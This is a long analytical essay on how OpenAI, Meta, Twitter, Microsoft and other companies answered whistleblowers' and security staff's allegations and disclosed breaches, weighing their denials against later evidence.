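According to the remark, if Aschenbrenner reported it accurately, the leak alone would have earned him a warning, and the memo turned the warning into a dismissal. On that account, OpenAI could truthfully say that it dismissed him for leaking, since the leak was one of two causes. But in July 2024 Liz Bourgeois said that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation". That contradicts him, and it is one of the few flat denials OpenAI has given a former employee.

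Even if this denial is true, executives may have objected strongly to his bypassing them to go to the board, but not to his worrying about foreign spies. Bourgeois did not draw that distinction, though OpenAI drew a similar one two years later. Outsiders have only his account of the remark and her denial to go on.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Korbak and Balesni worked on AI safety as researchers, and Wang as a programme manager. Their dispute with OpenAI is about what staff may share with outside experts and whether staff can speak freely. The company alleged poor security in this case, and the three did not claim that OpenAI protected its weights badly.

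The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and OpenAI said that day that it had parted ways with three people for breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). It also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three had given company details to an outside group that tests AI models, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*). If that is right, and the details about its systems were unpublished, they were probably research secrets.

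A week later, the three gave their side in posts on X and in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three of the company's oversight bodies.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him which conversation was the problem or put anything in writing, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In the letter, he and his colleagues added that OpenAI had been developing its policies for the investigation while conducting it.

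Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still read a model's written reasoning and catch misbehaviour. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had discussed the work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

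Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had permission to use the executive's account for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. She accidentally opened a sensitive one and told the executive within minutes.

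OpenAI answered on X on 9 October. It also gave NPR a statement and a memo for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In the memo, an unnamed research leader had told staff two days earlier that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

| What the three said | What OpenAI said | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI punished them for putting safety first | The decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" | Denied |
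| It told Korbak that the problem was how he communicated with METR | The mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, in NPR's paraphrase | Conceded by implication that this work was part of the complaint, if NPR paraphrased accurately |
| The rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still taking shape | The three broke "clear policies" | Disputed in general terms |
| Wang had asked IT to remove her access to the inbox | Nothing specific | Unanswered |
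| They did not leak a September story about OpenAI's Astra model becoming harder to monitor | Nothing specific | Unanswered |
| OpenAI may use the dismissals to end its work with METR | It is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors | Narrowed, since the assessors need not include METR |

The second row matters because OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. Its statement to NPR suggests a link, though not the only one. In the same statement, OpenAI said the three had broken its policies more than once, which could mean that each did so repeatedly or that the company counted several breaches among them. Because the statement covers all three people together, readers also can't tell how serious each case was. Mishandling sensitive information could mean giving a rival the design of a new model or opening an email by accident.

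CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the phrase "clear policies" from the X statement. This is the most testable claim OpenAI made, and it is in some tension with the internal memo, whose author "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. One recommendation was that OpenAI should set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess. Agreeing with this isn't quite an implied concession, because OpenAI could still have had clear rules about secrets, but it suggests that the rules for working with outside organisations could have been clearer.

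OpenAI also relied heavily on the word "trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". AFP's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company alleged a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed. A breach of trust can mean a broken rule, which an investigator can establish, or a manager's loss of confidence in someone, which frequent criticism can cause even if no rule was broken.

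The researchers also chose their words carefully. They wrote that Korbak "made every effort" to act within the policies of the time, not that he had acted within them, and that they did not "believe" they had gone outside the mandates of their jobs. Wang concedes in her account that she opened the email. They were most direct in denying that they had leaked the September story and that Balesni had shared intellectual property. They did not say outright anywhere in the letter that none of them had broken a policy. That omission isn't an admission, because people can't easily deny a charge that nobody has spelled out to them.

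OpenAI had not publicly identified the policy, the information or the people who received it. It had not said whether other employees had shared similar material, or whether the three had a chance to answer the findings before it fired them. The three said they had heard rumours about a board-level memo but that OpenAI never raised it with them, although nobody has shown that the memo was a reason for the dismissals.

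### Why both sides may be telling the truth

Suppose a researcher at Larkfield AI, the invented company, emails an outside tester: "Our monitoring misses half of what the new model does, and I've attached the design that causes it." Larkfield dismisses her for sending the design. The company can truthfully say that it welcomes concerns about monitoring and dismissed her for how she shared hers, not for raising them. Her own account, that she lost her job for an email warning the tester, is also true.

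To find out whether Larkfield retaliated, an outsider would need to know whether it would also have dismissed her for sending the same attachment for a routine reason, such as helping the tester install software. If so, the rule explains the dismissal, but otherwise she was probably dismissed because of her warning.

Neither OpenAI's denial nor Balesni's statement that the dismissals were a pretext therefore settles whether OpenAI retaliated. Better evidence probably exists, but OpenAI holds most of it.

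| Evidence | What would support OpenAI | What would support the three |
|---|---|---|
| The policy text, with dates | It plainly forbade what each of them did, when they did it | It was vague, or OpenAI tightened it afterwards |
| Past enforcement | OpenAI dismissed people for similar breaches who had never raised a concern | It let similar breaches pass, or gave warnings |
| Timing | The investigation began with a suspected breach | It began after an argument about safety |
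| The investigation file | It lists particular breaches and each person's answer to them | It dwells on their opinions, or nobody asked for their answers |

The enforcement record would probably be the most informative evidence. Suppose 40 employees broke the same rule in a year, 10 of whom had criticised the company's safety work, and the company dismissed three people, all critics. If it had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance of getting only critics would be (10 × 9 × 8) / (40 × 39 × 38), or about 1.2%. This wouldn't prove retaliation, because the critics might have committed the worst breaches, but the company would need to explain the pattern.

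The timing fits more than one explanation for the dismissals. The METR report came out in late August, and The Information published its story about Astra on 1 September. The leak about its newest model would naturally have led OpenAI to examine who was talking to outsiders, and it might have found unrelated breaches. It might also have examined the same people because it was annoyed by METR's findings. The New York Times story about two employees' warnings appeared on 29 September, two days before the dismissals became public, so it is unlikely to have prompted them if the investigation was as thorough as OpenAI claimed.

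Aschenbrenner's case resembles Korbak's and Balesni's. All three had shared safety work with outside specialists, and all three said that this was normal at OpenAI at the time. OpenAI may tolerate such sharing until it wants to get rid of someone, or safety researchers, who depend on outside colleagues more than most staff do, may keep misjudging what they are allowed to share. In either case, the letter's request for written rules makes sense. After 2024, OpenAI had good reason to know that safety staff and managers disagreed about what could be shared.

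### What a company may publish about people it dismissed

OpenAI had legitimate reasons to give the press few details. An employer that publishes a false accusation can lose a defamation suit, and "she passed our designs to an outsider" is much riskier to say than "she violated our policies" because a court can more easily find it false. California's constitution protects privacy against companies as well as the state. An investigation file may also name witnesses who spoke in confidence, and anything the company publishes can become evidence if the dismissed employees sue.

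These reasons justify withholding some facts more than others. A general policy contains nothing private about anyone, so OpenAI could have published the text with any sensitive examples removed. It could also have said whether an outside firm ran the investigation.

Privacy is an even weaker reason for telling the employees themselves so little. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with its specific concerns, and a private letter to him about his own conduct would not invade his privacy. Fear of a lawsuit explains the silence better. Most employees in California work "at will", so their employer can usually dismiss them without giving a reason, and lawyers often advise employers not to put one in writing unless they have to. That advice makes sense whether or not the company did anything wrong. The three may still be able to get some documents, since California gives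 former employees a right to inspect many of their personnel records.

METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. It may have promised OpenAI confidentiality, and it still needed the company's permission to study its models.

### The case for keeping defences secret

A company's strongest argument for withholding details is that they could help attackers. Before breaking in, a competent attacker has to learn which systems hold the valuable material, who can reach them and what sets off an alarm. That can take weeks, and each wrong guess risks discovery. If OpenAI had answered Saunders by explaining how its access controls work and which gaps it had closed, it might have saved a spy service much of this effort. Details that are harmless on their own can also help an attacker when combined. A date from one spokesperson, a product name from another and a job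 advertisement may together identify the system worth attacking.

Cryptographers have a well-known objection to security that depends on hiding how a system works. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has the whole system. Only the key has to be secret, and an army can change a key quickly. The same reasoning applies to a company's defences, which hundreds of employees know and will still remember after they leave. If spies could copy the weights as soon as they learned how the controls work, one disgruntled engineer could expose the weights by describing the controls.

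Kerckhoffs's principle warns against depending on secrecy, but it doesn't require anyone to publish everything, and a sound defence can still gain some time from secrecy. The principle also fits ciphers better than companies. Experts can study a cipher's design for years, whereas a company's network has many accidental weaknesses, such as a forgotten account or a badly configured server, which nobody can design to survive publication. A company that has just learned of such a weakness should keep quiet about it until it has fixed it.

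That argument no longer applies once the flaw is fixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. AI companies may need longer to fix their internal systems. But by July 2024 OpenAI had had more than a year to repair its staff forum, and it said it had done so.

The month of an incident, the kind of asset affected and who investigated are of almost no use to an attacker. The thief already knows what he took and when. A second thief might be somewhat encouraged to learn that someone once got in, but would not learn how. But Larkfield's statement that it had logged downloads "since June" would reassure anyone who had stolen its weights in May, and a company that confirms the theft of its weights may attract buyers for them. These are reasons to withhold particular facts, but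 not to withhold all of them.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that such facts are safe to publish. After the Hugging Face incident, it gave dates and named the firm that checked its findings, and after the Axios compromise it described its own configuration mistake. It presumably judged that these details would not help future attackers much.

OpenAI can't publish a secret to prove that an employee it dismissed had shared it. It could still name the category of information, such as training methods, board papers or staff records. Bloomberg's source gave a category within hours, so OpenAI would have revealed little by confirming or correcting it.

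### OpenAI's exit agreements

Confidentiality also affects which allegations reach the public. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently resigned, refused to sign, although he thought this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Aschenbrenner said he had turned down equity worth nearly a million dollars rather than sign.

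Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said the clause should never have been in the documents, apologised, and said he had not known about it. He conceded much more than OpenAI usually does by admitting that the clause existed and was wrong. But OpenAI would have had no need to take back equity if the threat alone got employees to sign. Days later Vox published company documents that gave OpenAI such powers and bore Altman's signature. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

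OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers. It also released former employees from existing clauses, except where the company had agreed not to disparage them in return. In June, current and former employees of AI companies published a letter, which thezvi discusses, asking for safe ways to report dangers. They accepted that companies could keep protecting trade secrets.

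In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

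OpenAI's denial was narrower than the complaint to the SEC. The complaint was about contracts that employees had signed, and OpenAI answered with a policy and a change to its current paperwork. A contract can take away rights that a policy grants, and a nervous employee deciding whether to call a regulator would probably look at the contract. OpenAI did not address the alleged consent requirement or the rewards. It also conceded nothing about whether the old terms were illegal, and the complaint is only an accusation.

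The old terms should change how outsiders interpret former employees' near silence about OpenAI's security before May 2024. If the agreements deterred most people from complaining in public, the lack of complaints, like a "no evidence" statement from a weak investigation, should barely have lowered an outsider's estimate of the chance of a serious weakness. The people who did speak were unusual, since they were willing to give up a large sum of money or had not signed. They may have been more alarmed than their colleagues, or just less in need of the money.

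OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause, but former employees must still keep the company's secrets. A former engineer can now call OpenAI's security terrible, but may be sued for explaining which system lacks logs. This gives employees a reason to keep their allegations vague, and a company can then disagree just as vaguely.

Korbak and his colleagues feared that their dismissals would silence people still working at OpenAI. A month later, five people did describe the company's weaknesses to Reuters, but they all spoke anonymously, and readers can't tell how many others decided not to talk.

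## How Meta, Twitter and Microsoft answered their own security staff

Meta and Twitter each said that former security staff who had publicly accused them were bad at their jobs. OpenAI did not say this about the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026, whom it accused of breaking rules. The Meta and Twitter disputes, and a third at Microsoft, concern products and user data, not model weights. They are still useful here because the accusers gave their names and far more detail than Aschenbrenner did, so the companies had many specific claims to dispute.

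### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig joined WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, in September 2021, after working in security at PayPal and Capital One. On 10 February 2025 he learned that he was losing his job. That September he sued Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and four other managers. Baig's *Complaint for Violations of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2025) relies on a law that protects employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud and breaches of financial rules.

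His best-known allegation dates from his first months at the company, when he says he and Meta's central security team ran a red-team exercise, attacking the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The exercise allegedly showed that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy it without leaving a record. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its own staff can't read them, but it holds other data about its users. *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025) gives an example from the suit: any of these engineers could have found out where an elected official was while messaging, and the phone number of the person they were messaging.

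Baig also alleged that WhatsApp had no complete list of the data it collected or the systems that stored it, and no round-the-clock team watching for intrusions. According to CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation*, he told executives in 2022 that ten engineers worked on security, while companies of similar size had around 200. He said hijackers took over about 100,000 accounts a day. In January 2024 he wrote to Zuckerberg that the central security team had falsified reports to hide decisions not to fix some of the risks.

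| What Baig alleged | What Meta said | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data | He is making "distorted claims" | Disputed in general terms; the number is unanswered |
| WhatsApp could not tell when an engineer misused that access | It has a "strong record of protecting people's privacy" | Unanswered |
| The central security team falsified reports | His claims misrepresent the team's "ongoing hard work" | Disputed in general terms |
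| He was WhatsApp's head of security | He was a software engineering manager with several directors above him | Denied as to his formal title |
| Meta dismissed him because of his warnings | It dismissed him for poor performance, and a federal agency rejected his complaint | Denied |

Meta gave specific answers only in the last two rows, which are about Baig himself. It called the claims about WhatsApp's systems "distorted", but much of a distorted claim can still be true. Meta could have meant that 1,500 engineers had access but needed it for their work, or that the number was right in 2021 and far too high by 2025.

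Meta had known about these complaints for years, so a short deadline doesn't explain why its statement was vague. The statement was also clearly prepared. Carl Woog of WhatsApp gave it to CyberScoop, and Andy Stone of Meta posted the same sentence on X, according to SecurityWeek's *Ex-WhatsApp Employee Sues Meta Over Vulnerabilities, Retaliation*. The likeliest innocent explanation for the vagueness is the lawsuit, since anything Meta said about access to user data could have come up in court. But Meta still discussed the former employee's job title and work.

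In Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), WhatsApp spokesman Zade Alsawah says that Baig joined and left as a "level 1" manager. Baig's lawyer responded by sending the reporter emails in which Meta employees called him head of security. Both could be right about his title, because large companies often give people a payroll grade and a different everyday description. His rank might affect how much he could see of the rest of Meta, but it has little bearing on a test that he says he ran with the central security team, which presumably has its own record of the results.

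Meta did more than assert that Baig's work was poor. It told SecurityWeek that several senior engineers had independently judged the work to be below expectations. But Baig says he first heard criticism three days after he raised his concerns, from a supervisor who had praised his "extreme focus and clarity" three months earlier. He also says that later reviews cited his security complaints as a reason for marking him down. If he is right, the dispute partly caused his poor record, and Meta can't also use that record as independent evidence about him. Outsiders would therefore learn more from knowing when the engineers made their judgements than from knowing how many engineers made them.

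Another manager allegedly called one of Baig's security reports "the worst doc I have seen in my life" and warned that executives would fire him for writing it. The remark could mean that the report was badly written, or that it was accurate and nobody wanted its contents in writing, and reading the report would probably settle which.

### What the agency and the court decided

Meta gave reporters two letters about Baig's complaint to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that first handles retaliation claims under this law. In one, which CyberScoop quotes, OSHA wrote that his allegations did not make even a preliminary case. It saw no likely link between his warnings and his treatment, largely because Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour. OSHA took this from documents Baig himself supplied, so it is good evidence for Meta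 on retaliation.

But the first letter is dated 13 February 2025, three days after Baig learned he was losing his job, so OSHA can't have spent long investigating the dismissal. The second letter, from April, told him the agency had dismissed his complaint and that he could appeal. Alsawah went further, telling CyberScoop that the investigation had cleared WhatsApp of any wrongdoing in the firing. As CyberScoop describes them, neither letter concerns how many engineers could see user data, which OSHA was not investigating.

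Baig then took the case to a federal court, as the law allows after 180 days without a final decision on a complaint. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed it but left him free to try again. She found that he had not sufficiently alleged that he reported violations of the financial regulator's rules on disclosing cybersecurity problems, or facts that would amount to fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Kim (2026) adds in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls, which the law also covers.

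At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would break the law. Beeler could have believed the whole allegation about the 1,500 engineers and still ruled for Meta, because an employee who reports bad security isn't necessarily reporting fraud. The ruling therefore doesn't mean that Meta refuted him, though people who read only the headlines could easily think so.

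By late October 2026 Baig had filed a fourth version of his complaint, and Meta had asked the court to dismiss it permanently. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta argued that he was repeating theories the court had already rejected and still hadn't shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his legally protected reports. Because a defendant does not normally have to admit or deny each allegation until the judge has ruled on such a request, Meta had not had to tell the court how many engineers had access, more than a year after he sued.

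Regulators may be better able to find out. Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a 2020 privacy order against Meta, had interviewed Baig. Three US senators, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley, have also asked Meta about WhatsApp, citing much larger numbers. They wrote that, according to whistleblower disclosures, 87,599 employees across Meta had access to information about WhatsApp users' devices in February 2025, and 41,225 had access to phone numbers. The first figure is higher than the roughly 77,000 employees Meta reported at the end of March 2025. It may include contractors or unclosed old accounts, or it may be wrong. Meta could check it against its own access lists and publish a correction without helping an attacker.

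### When the accuser's record is relevant

A company can fairly bring up an accuser's poor work record when outsiders have only the accuser's word for a claim. An engineer who often misread systems may have misread this one too, and someone with a grudge may exaggerate. But the kind of failing matters, since missed deadlines and quarrels with colleagues are hardly a reason to think someone miscounted the people with access to a database.

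The accuser's record matters much less once there are documents. Suppose an outsider thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If a level-headed employee is six times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, hearing it from that employee raises the chance that it is true to 86%. If a resentful employee is only twice as likely to make it when it is true, the chance rises to 67%. Now suppose the employee also produces an access list with 1,500 names on it, and such a list is 50 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true. The chance becomes 99.7% with the level-headed employee and 99% with the resentful one. The difference between the two employees was 19 percentage points before the list appeared and less than one afterwards.

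These numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that a resentful employee is no more likely than any other to have forged the list. A company that suspects forgery can produce the genuine list, and it gains nothing by pointing out that the person holding the forged one had a bad performance review.

Woog called Baig's conduct a "familiar playbook", in which a dismissed employee goes public with distorted claims. Many named accusers probably are dismissed employees, but that would likely be true even if all of them were telling the truth, because people who still work at a company risk their jobs by criticising it under their own names.

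Outsiders usually learn more by asking how the accuser knows. In July 2026 a different judge in the same court district, Rita Lin, dismissed a large class action over WhatsApp's privacy promises. The plaintiffs had relied on unnamed whistleblowers without giving facts to show how those people knew what they claimed, according to National Law Review's *ANONYMOUS AND UNSUBSTANTIATED* (2026). Lin also refused Meta's request to penalise the plaintiffs for suing. Baig shows much better how he knows, because he identifies himself, the exercise and the team that took part. It is still his account, and Meta is more likely than he is to have the results.

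### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

According to Hendrix's summary of Baig's suit, Jonathan Lee, who ran public policy for WhatsApp, wondered aloud in one meeting whether the company would end up like "Mudge at Twitter". Mudge is the hacker name of Peiter Zatko. Twitter hired him in November 2020, a few months after intruders took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Bill Gates and others to promote a cryptocurrency scam. It dismissed him in January 2022.

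That July Zatko sent a disclosure of about 200 pages to several federal agencies, The Stack reports. He alleged that too many employees had access to Twitter's central controls and most sensitive information without proper oversight. He also alleged that senior executives had tried to cover up serious weaknesses, and that at least one employee might be working for a foreign intelligence service, according to a CNN report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ex-Twitter Security Chief Peiter 'Mudge' Zatko Files Blockbuster Whistleblower Report* (2022).

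Twitter's spokesperson began with Zatko's dismissal, which the company attributed to "ineffective leadership and poor performance". The spokesperson then described a "false narrative" full of inaccuracies and lacking important context. Those last two complaints are in tension, because people usually ask for context when a statement is accurate but misleading. A narrative can also be false even if most of its facts are true, so Twitter could have accepted many of Zatko's claims without contradicting itself.

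In a memo to staff, which appears in Mediaite's *Twitter CEO Shreds Blockbuster Whistleblower Report as 'False Narrative Riddle With Inconsistencies'*, chief executive Parag Agrawal said that Twitter was still reviewing the redacted claims published in the press. He carefully limited his verdict to "what we've seen so far", a qualification that the headline omits.

Agrawal added that Zatko had been "accountable for many aspects of this work", as TIME reports. This is a reasonable criticism of Zatko, who had 14 months to improve things and may have been blaming others for his own failures. But it is a weak defence of Twitter, because if the man in charge of security was ineffective for over a year, the company's security was probably worse as a result. His job also put him in an unusually good position to know how secure Twitter was.

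The spokesperson also complained of Zatko's "opportunistic timing". Elon Musk was then trying to get out of buying Twitter for $44 billion, as The Fader's *Former Twitter security chief blows whistle on company's "egregious deficiencies"* (2022) explains, and the disclosure gave his lawyers new arguments. Zatko's lawyers said that he had begun the disclosure process before Musk got involved. The timing is evidence about Zatko's motives, but it doesn't show whether he was right about who could reach Twitter's controls.

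One part of Twitter's response was more useful because an auditor could check it. The company told CNN that engineers and product staff could access the platform if they had a specific business reason, and that departments such as finance and sales could not. Twitter thereby conceded that access extended well beyond a small team of administrators, but it didn't say how many people had access or who decided what counted as a reason.

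In September 2022 Zatko testified to senators under oath. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that Twitter's staff "don't know what data they have, where it lives, or where it came from". He also said that the FBI had warned Twitter about a Chinese agent on its payroll. Twitter answered that the hearing only confirmed the inconsistencies in his story. The oath made lying riskier, but the testimony came from the same witness and largely repeated his earlier claims.

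A former Twitter engineer who knew the code gave an account that supports Zatko's claim about access. In January 2023 the Washington Post reported that the engineer had told Congress and the FTC that any engineer could still turn on a tool, once called "GodMode", and tweet from anyone's account. Zatko's claim about foreign agents was at least plausible, because in August 2022 a jury had convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. But that man had left Twitter in 2015, so his conviction doesn't show that anyone was spying there in 2022.

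The alleged cover-up has not been tested in the same way. Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, just before a trial at which Zatko's claims would have come up, and no regulator appears to have published findings on most of those claims. The Wall Street Journal reported that Twitter agreed in June 2022 to pay Zatko about $7 million to settle a dispute over his lost pay. Companies settle such disputes for many reasons, so the payment is weak evidence about his performance and no evidence about Twitter's security.

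### Andrew Harris and Microsoft

Microsoft answered a similar accusation without criticising the man who made it. In June 2024 Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist, told the news organisation ProPublica that the company had set aside his warnings about a weakness in one of its login products.

The product, Active Directory Federation Services, lets employees sign in once to use many programs, including cloud services. It does this by issuing a digital pass signed with a secret key. Harris said he realised in 2016 that an intruder who broke into the server could steal the key and forge passes for anyone in the organisation. The cloud services would accept the forgeries, and investigators would have great trouble telling them from real passes.

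According to Harris, Microsoft's security response centre did not treat this as a vulnerability, because the attacker had to break into the customer's server first. He suggested that customers turn off the feature that signed people in automatically. Product managers objected that a public warning would alert hackers and could cost Microsoft government business while it was competing for large cloud contracts. Harris left in August 2020. That December, investigators uncovered the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian state hackers broke into US government agencies. At some of the victims, the hackers had forged passes in the way Harris described.

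Microsoft told ProPublica that protecting customers was always its highest priority. It said its assessment of the issue had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". It did not dispute ProPublica's findings.

| Point | Harris's account | Microsoft's position | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft knew about the weakness before the attack | He reported it repeatedly from 2016 | It assessed the issue more than once | Conceded by implication that it considered the issue, without dates |
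| When it first knew | 2016 | Its president told Congress in 2021 that it was November 2017 | Disputed |
| Whether this was a flaw in a Microsoft product | Yes | Its president told Congress that hackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product | Denied, though mostly a dispute about the word |
| Managers put government business first | Yes | Customers come first | Unanswered |

Both sides can most easily be right in the third row. Microsoft did not count a weakness as a vulnerability if an attacker could use it only after breaking in, so its president, Brad Smith, could say in 2021 that no vulnerability was involved. That distinction probably did little to reassure customers who had lost their email.

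The second row is a plain conflict about dates. Outside researchers published the technique in November 2017, and Smith had told Congress that Microsoft learned of it then. On the day ProPublica's article appeared, Representative Seth Magaziner asked Smith at a House committee hearing whether his earlier testimony had been wrong. Smith said he had been at the White House that morning, had not read the article, and would know more in a week. ProPublica had sent Microsoft detailed questions nearly two weeks earlier, so the company had had time to prepare him, though he may not have seen the questions himself.

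Smith did accept responsibility at that hearing for every failing identified in a government report, but the report covered a different intrusion, by Chinese hackers in 2023. Microsoft had first misdescribed the cause of that intrusion and later corrected its account. Readers who saw only that Smith had accepted responsibility could have thought he was conceding Harris's claims.

Criticizing Harris's work record would have helped Microsoft little, even if the record had been terrible, because the outside researchers had described the same weakness without relying on him and investigators had found hackers using it. His character matters mainly for what only he could report, such as what managers told him about government contracts, and even on those points ProPublica had interviewed former colleagues who supported his account.

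### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

No current or former employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI appears to have publicly made a security allegation as detailed as those of Baig, Zatko or Harris, so there are no comparable replies to examine.

This does not show that these companies are more secure. Their employees may be more satisfied, or more afraid of losing shares that have become very valuable. Reporters have also spent years building sources at OpenAI, and people with a complaint tend to go to a reporter who has already published one. Contracts can also deter employees from speaking publicly. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had barred people from criticising the company. He said Anthropic was removing such terms and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

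The absence of public complaints from employees can be weak evidence that a company is secure, as a case at Google shows. For about a year from May 2022, a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied hundreds of confidential files about the chips and software of the company's AI data centres to a personal account. When prosecutors charged him in March 2024, Google said that it had strict safeguards against such theft and had quickly referred the case to the authorities. The referral may well have been quick once Google knew, but it did not find out about the copying until late 2023. None of Ding's colleagues is known to have warned the public beforehand that an engineer could do this.

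## How earlier company denials about breaches held up

Outsiders have seldom been able to check an AI developer's reply against later disclosures. One of the few exceptions is the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI added to its account over several weeks. Statements about breaches at other technology companies are easier to check, because regulators, outside investigators or the companies themselves eventually established much of what had happened. LastPass, Okta and Microsoft each had to revise their public statements, but Cloudflare apparently has not had to. None of the four was answering a whistleblower, so they had less reason to be defensive than OpenAI had with Aschenbrenner.

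| Company | What it first said | What emerged | Time between | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastPass | 25 Aug 2022: "no evidence" of access to customer data or password vaults | A thief had copied customer data and backups of the vaults | 17 weeks | LastPass, after Amazon confirmed the copying |
| Okta | 20 Oct 2023: "no impact" on customers it had not contacted; 3 Nov: 134 customers, under 1% | The intruder also took the names and email addresses of nearly all users of its support system | 40 days; 26 days | Okta, though a press report came out before its public statement |
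| Microsoft | 6 Sept 2023: a signing key had probably leaked in a crash file | Microsoft had never found a crash file with the key in it | Just over six months | Microsoft, after repeated questions from a US review board |
| Cloudflare | 1 Feb 2024: no effect on customer data or systems | Nothing known that contradicts it | None | Nobody |

### LastPass and the second break-in

LastPass makes a password manager, which keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted "vault" that only the customer's master password can open. In August 2022 its chief executive, Karim Toubba, told customers that an intruder had used a developer's account to take source code and technical information. Toubba (2022) wrote in *Notice of Security Incident* that LastPass had seen "no evidence that this incident involved any access to customer data" or vaults. He repeated this more firmly on 15 September, saying that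 LastPass had completed its investigation with the security firm Mandiant and that the intruder had been active for only four days. On 30 November he told customers that someone had used information from the August theft to reach "certain elements" of their data. On 22 December he told them that this data included a backup of their vaults.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later reconstructed what was happening when Toubba wrote the first two statements. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), someone broke into the home computer of a second employee, a senior engineer, on 12 August, the day LastPass opened its formal investigation of the first intrusion. The intruder got in through a known flaw in Plex, a media program the engineer used privately, then recorded the engineer's master password and used it to open a work vault that held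 keys to the company's backups.

Reading the backups also required a key, which the first intruder had taken in encrypted form along with the source code. LastPass thought this key was safe because the means of decrypting it was stored elsewhere, in the vaults of only four senior employees, one of whom was the engineer with the Plex account.

The ICO dates the copying of the backups to between 19 August and 22 September, so a thief was partway through taking customers' data when Toubba told them on 15 September that it was "safe in our care". Alberta OIPC's *P2023-ND-014* (2023), a notice from the Canadian province's privacy commissioner, cites LastPass as saying that the thief copied the vaults between 8 and 22 September. If that is right, nobody had copied the vaults when Toubba made his first statement, but the statement was out of date two weeks later.

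Both statements may still be literally true, because they were only about "this incident", and the ICO agrees that the first intruder reached no customer data or vaults. But customers reading them in September wanted to know whether anyone had their passwords, regardless of which incident was responsible.

The investigation that Toubba called complete had also relied on poor evidence. The first intruder had covered their tracks, and the developer's laptop had undergone a scheduled upgrade at a bad time, so LastPass could not establish how the intruder got in or everything they had done. Toubba disclosed that LastPass did not know how the intruder got in, but he gave the four-day limit without similar caution. In *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions*, Toubba (2023) acknowledged that LastPass had declared the first incident closed and only later learned that it had led to the second.

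An automatic alert on 15 October contained some evidence of the second break-in, but LastPass's security team did not hear of it until 2 November. The alert went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff at a sister company, and there was confusion about who should deal with it.

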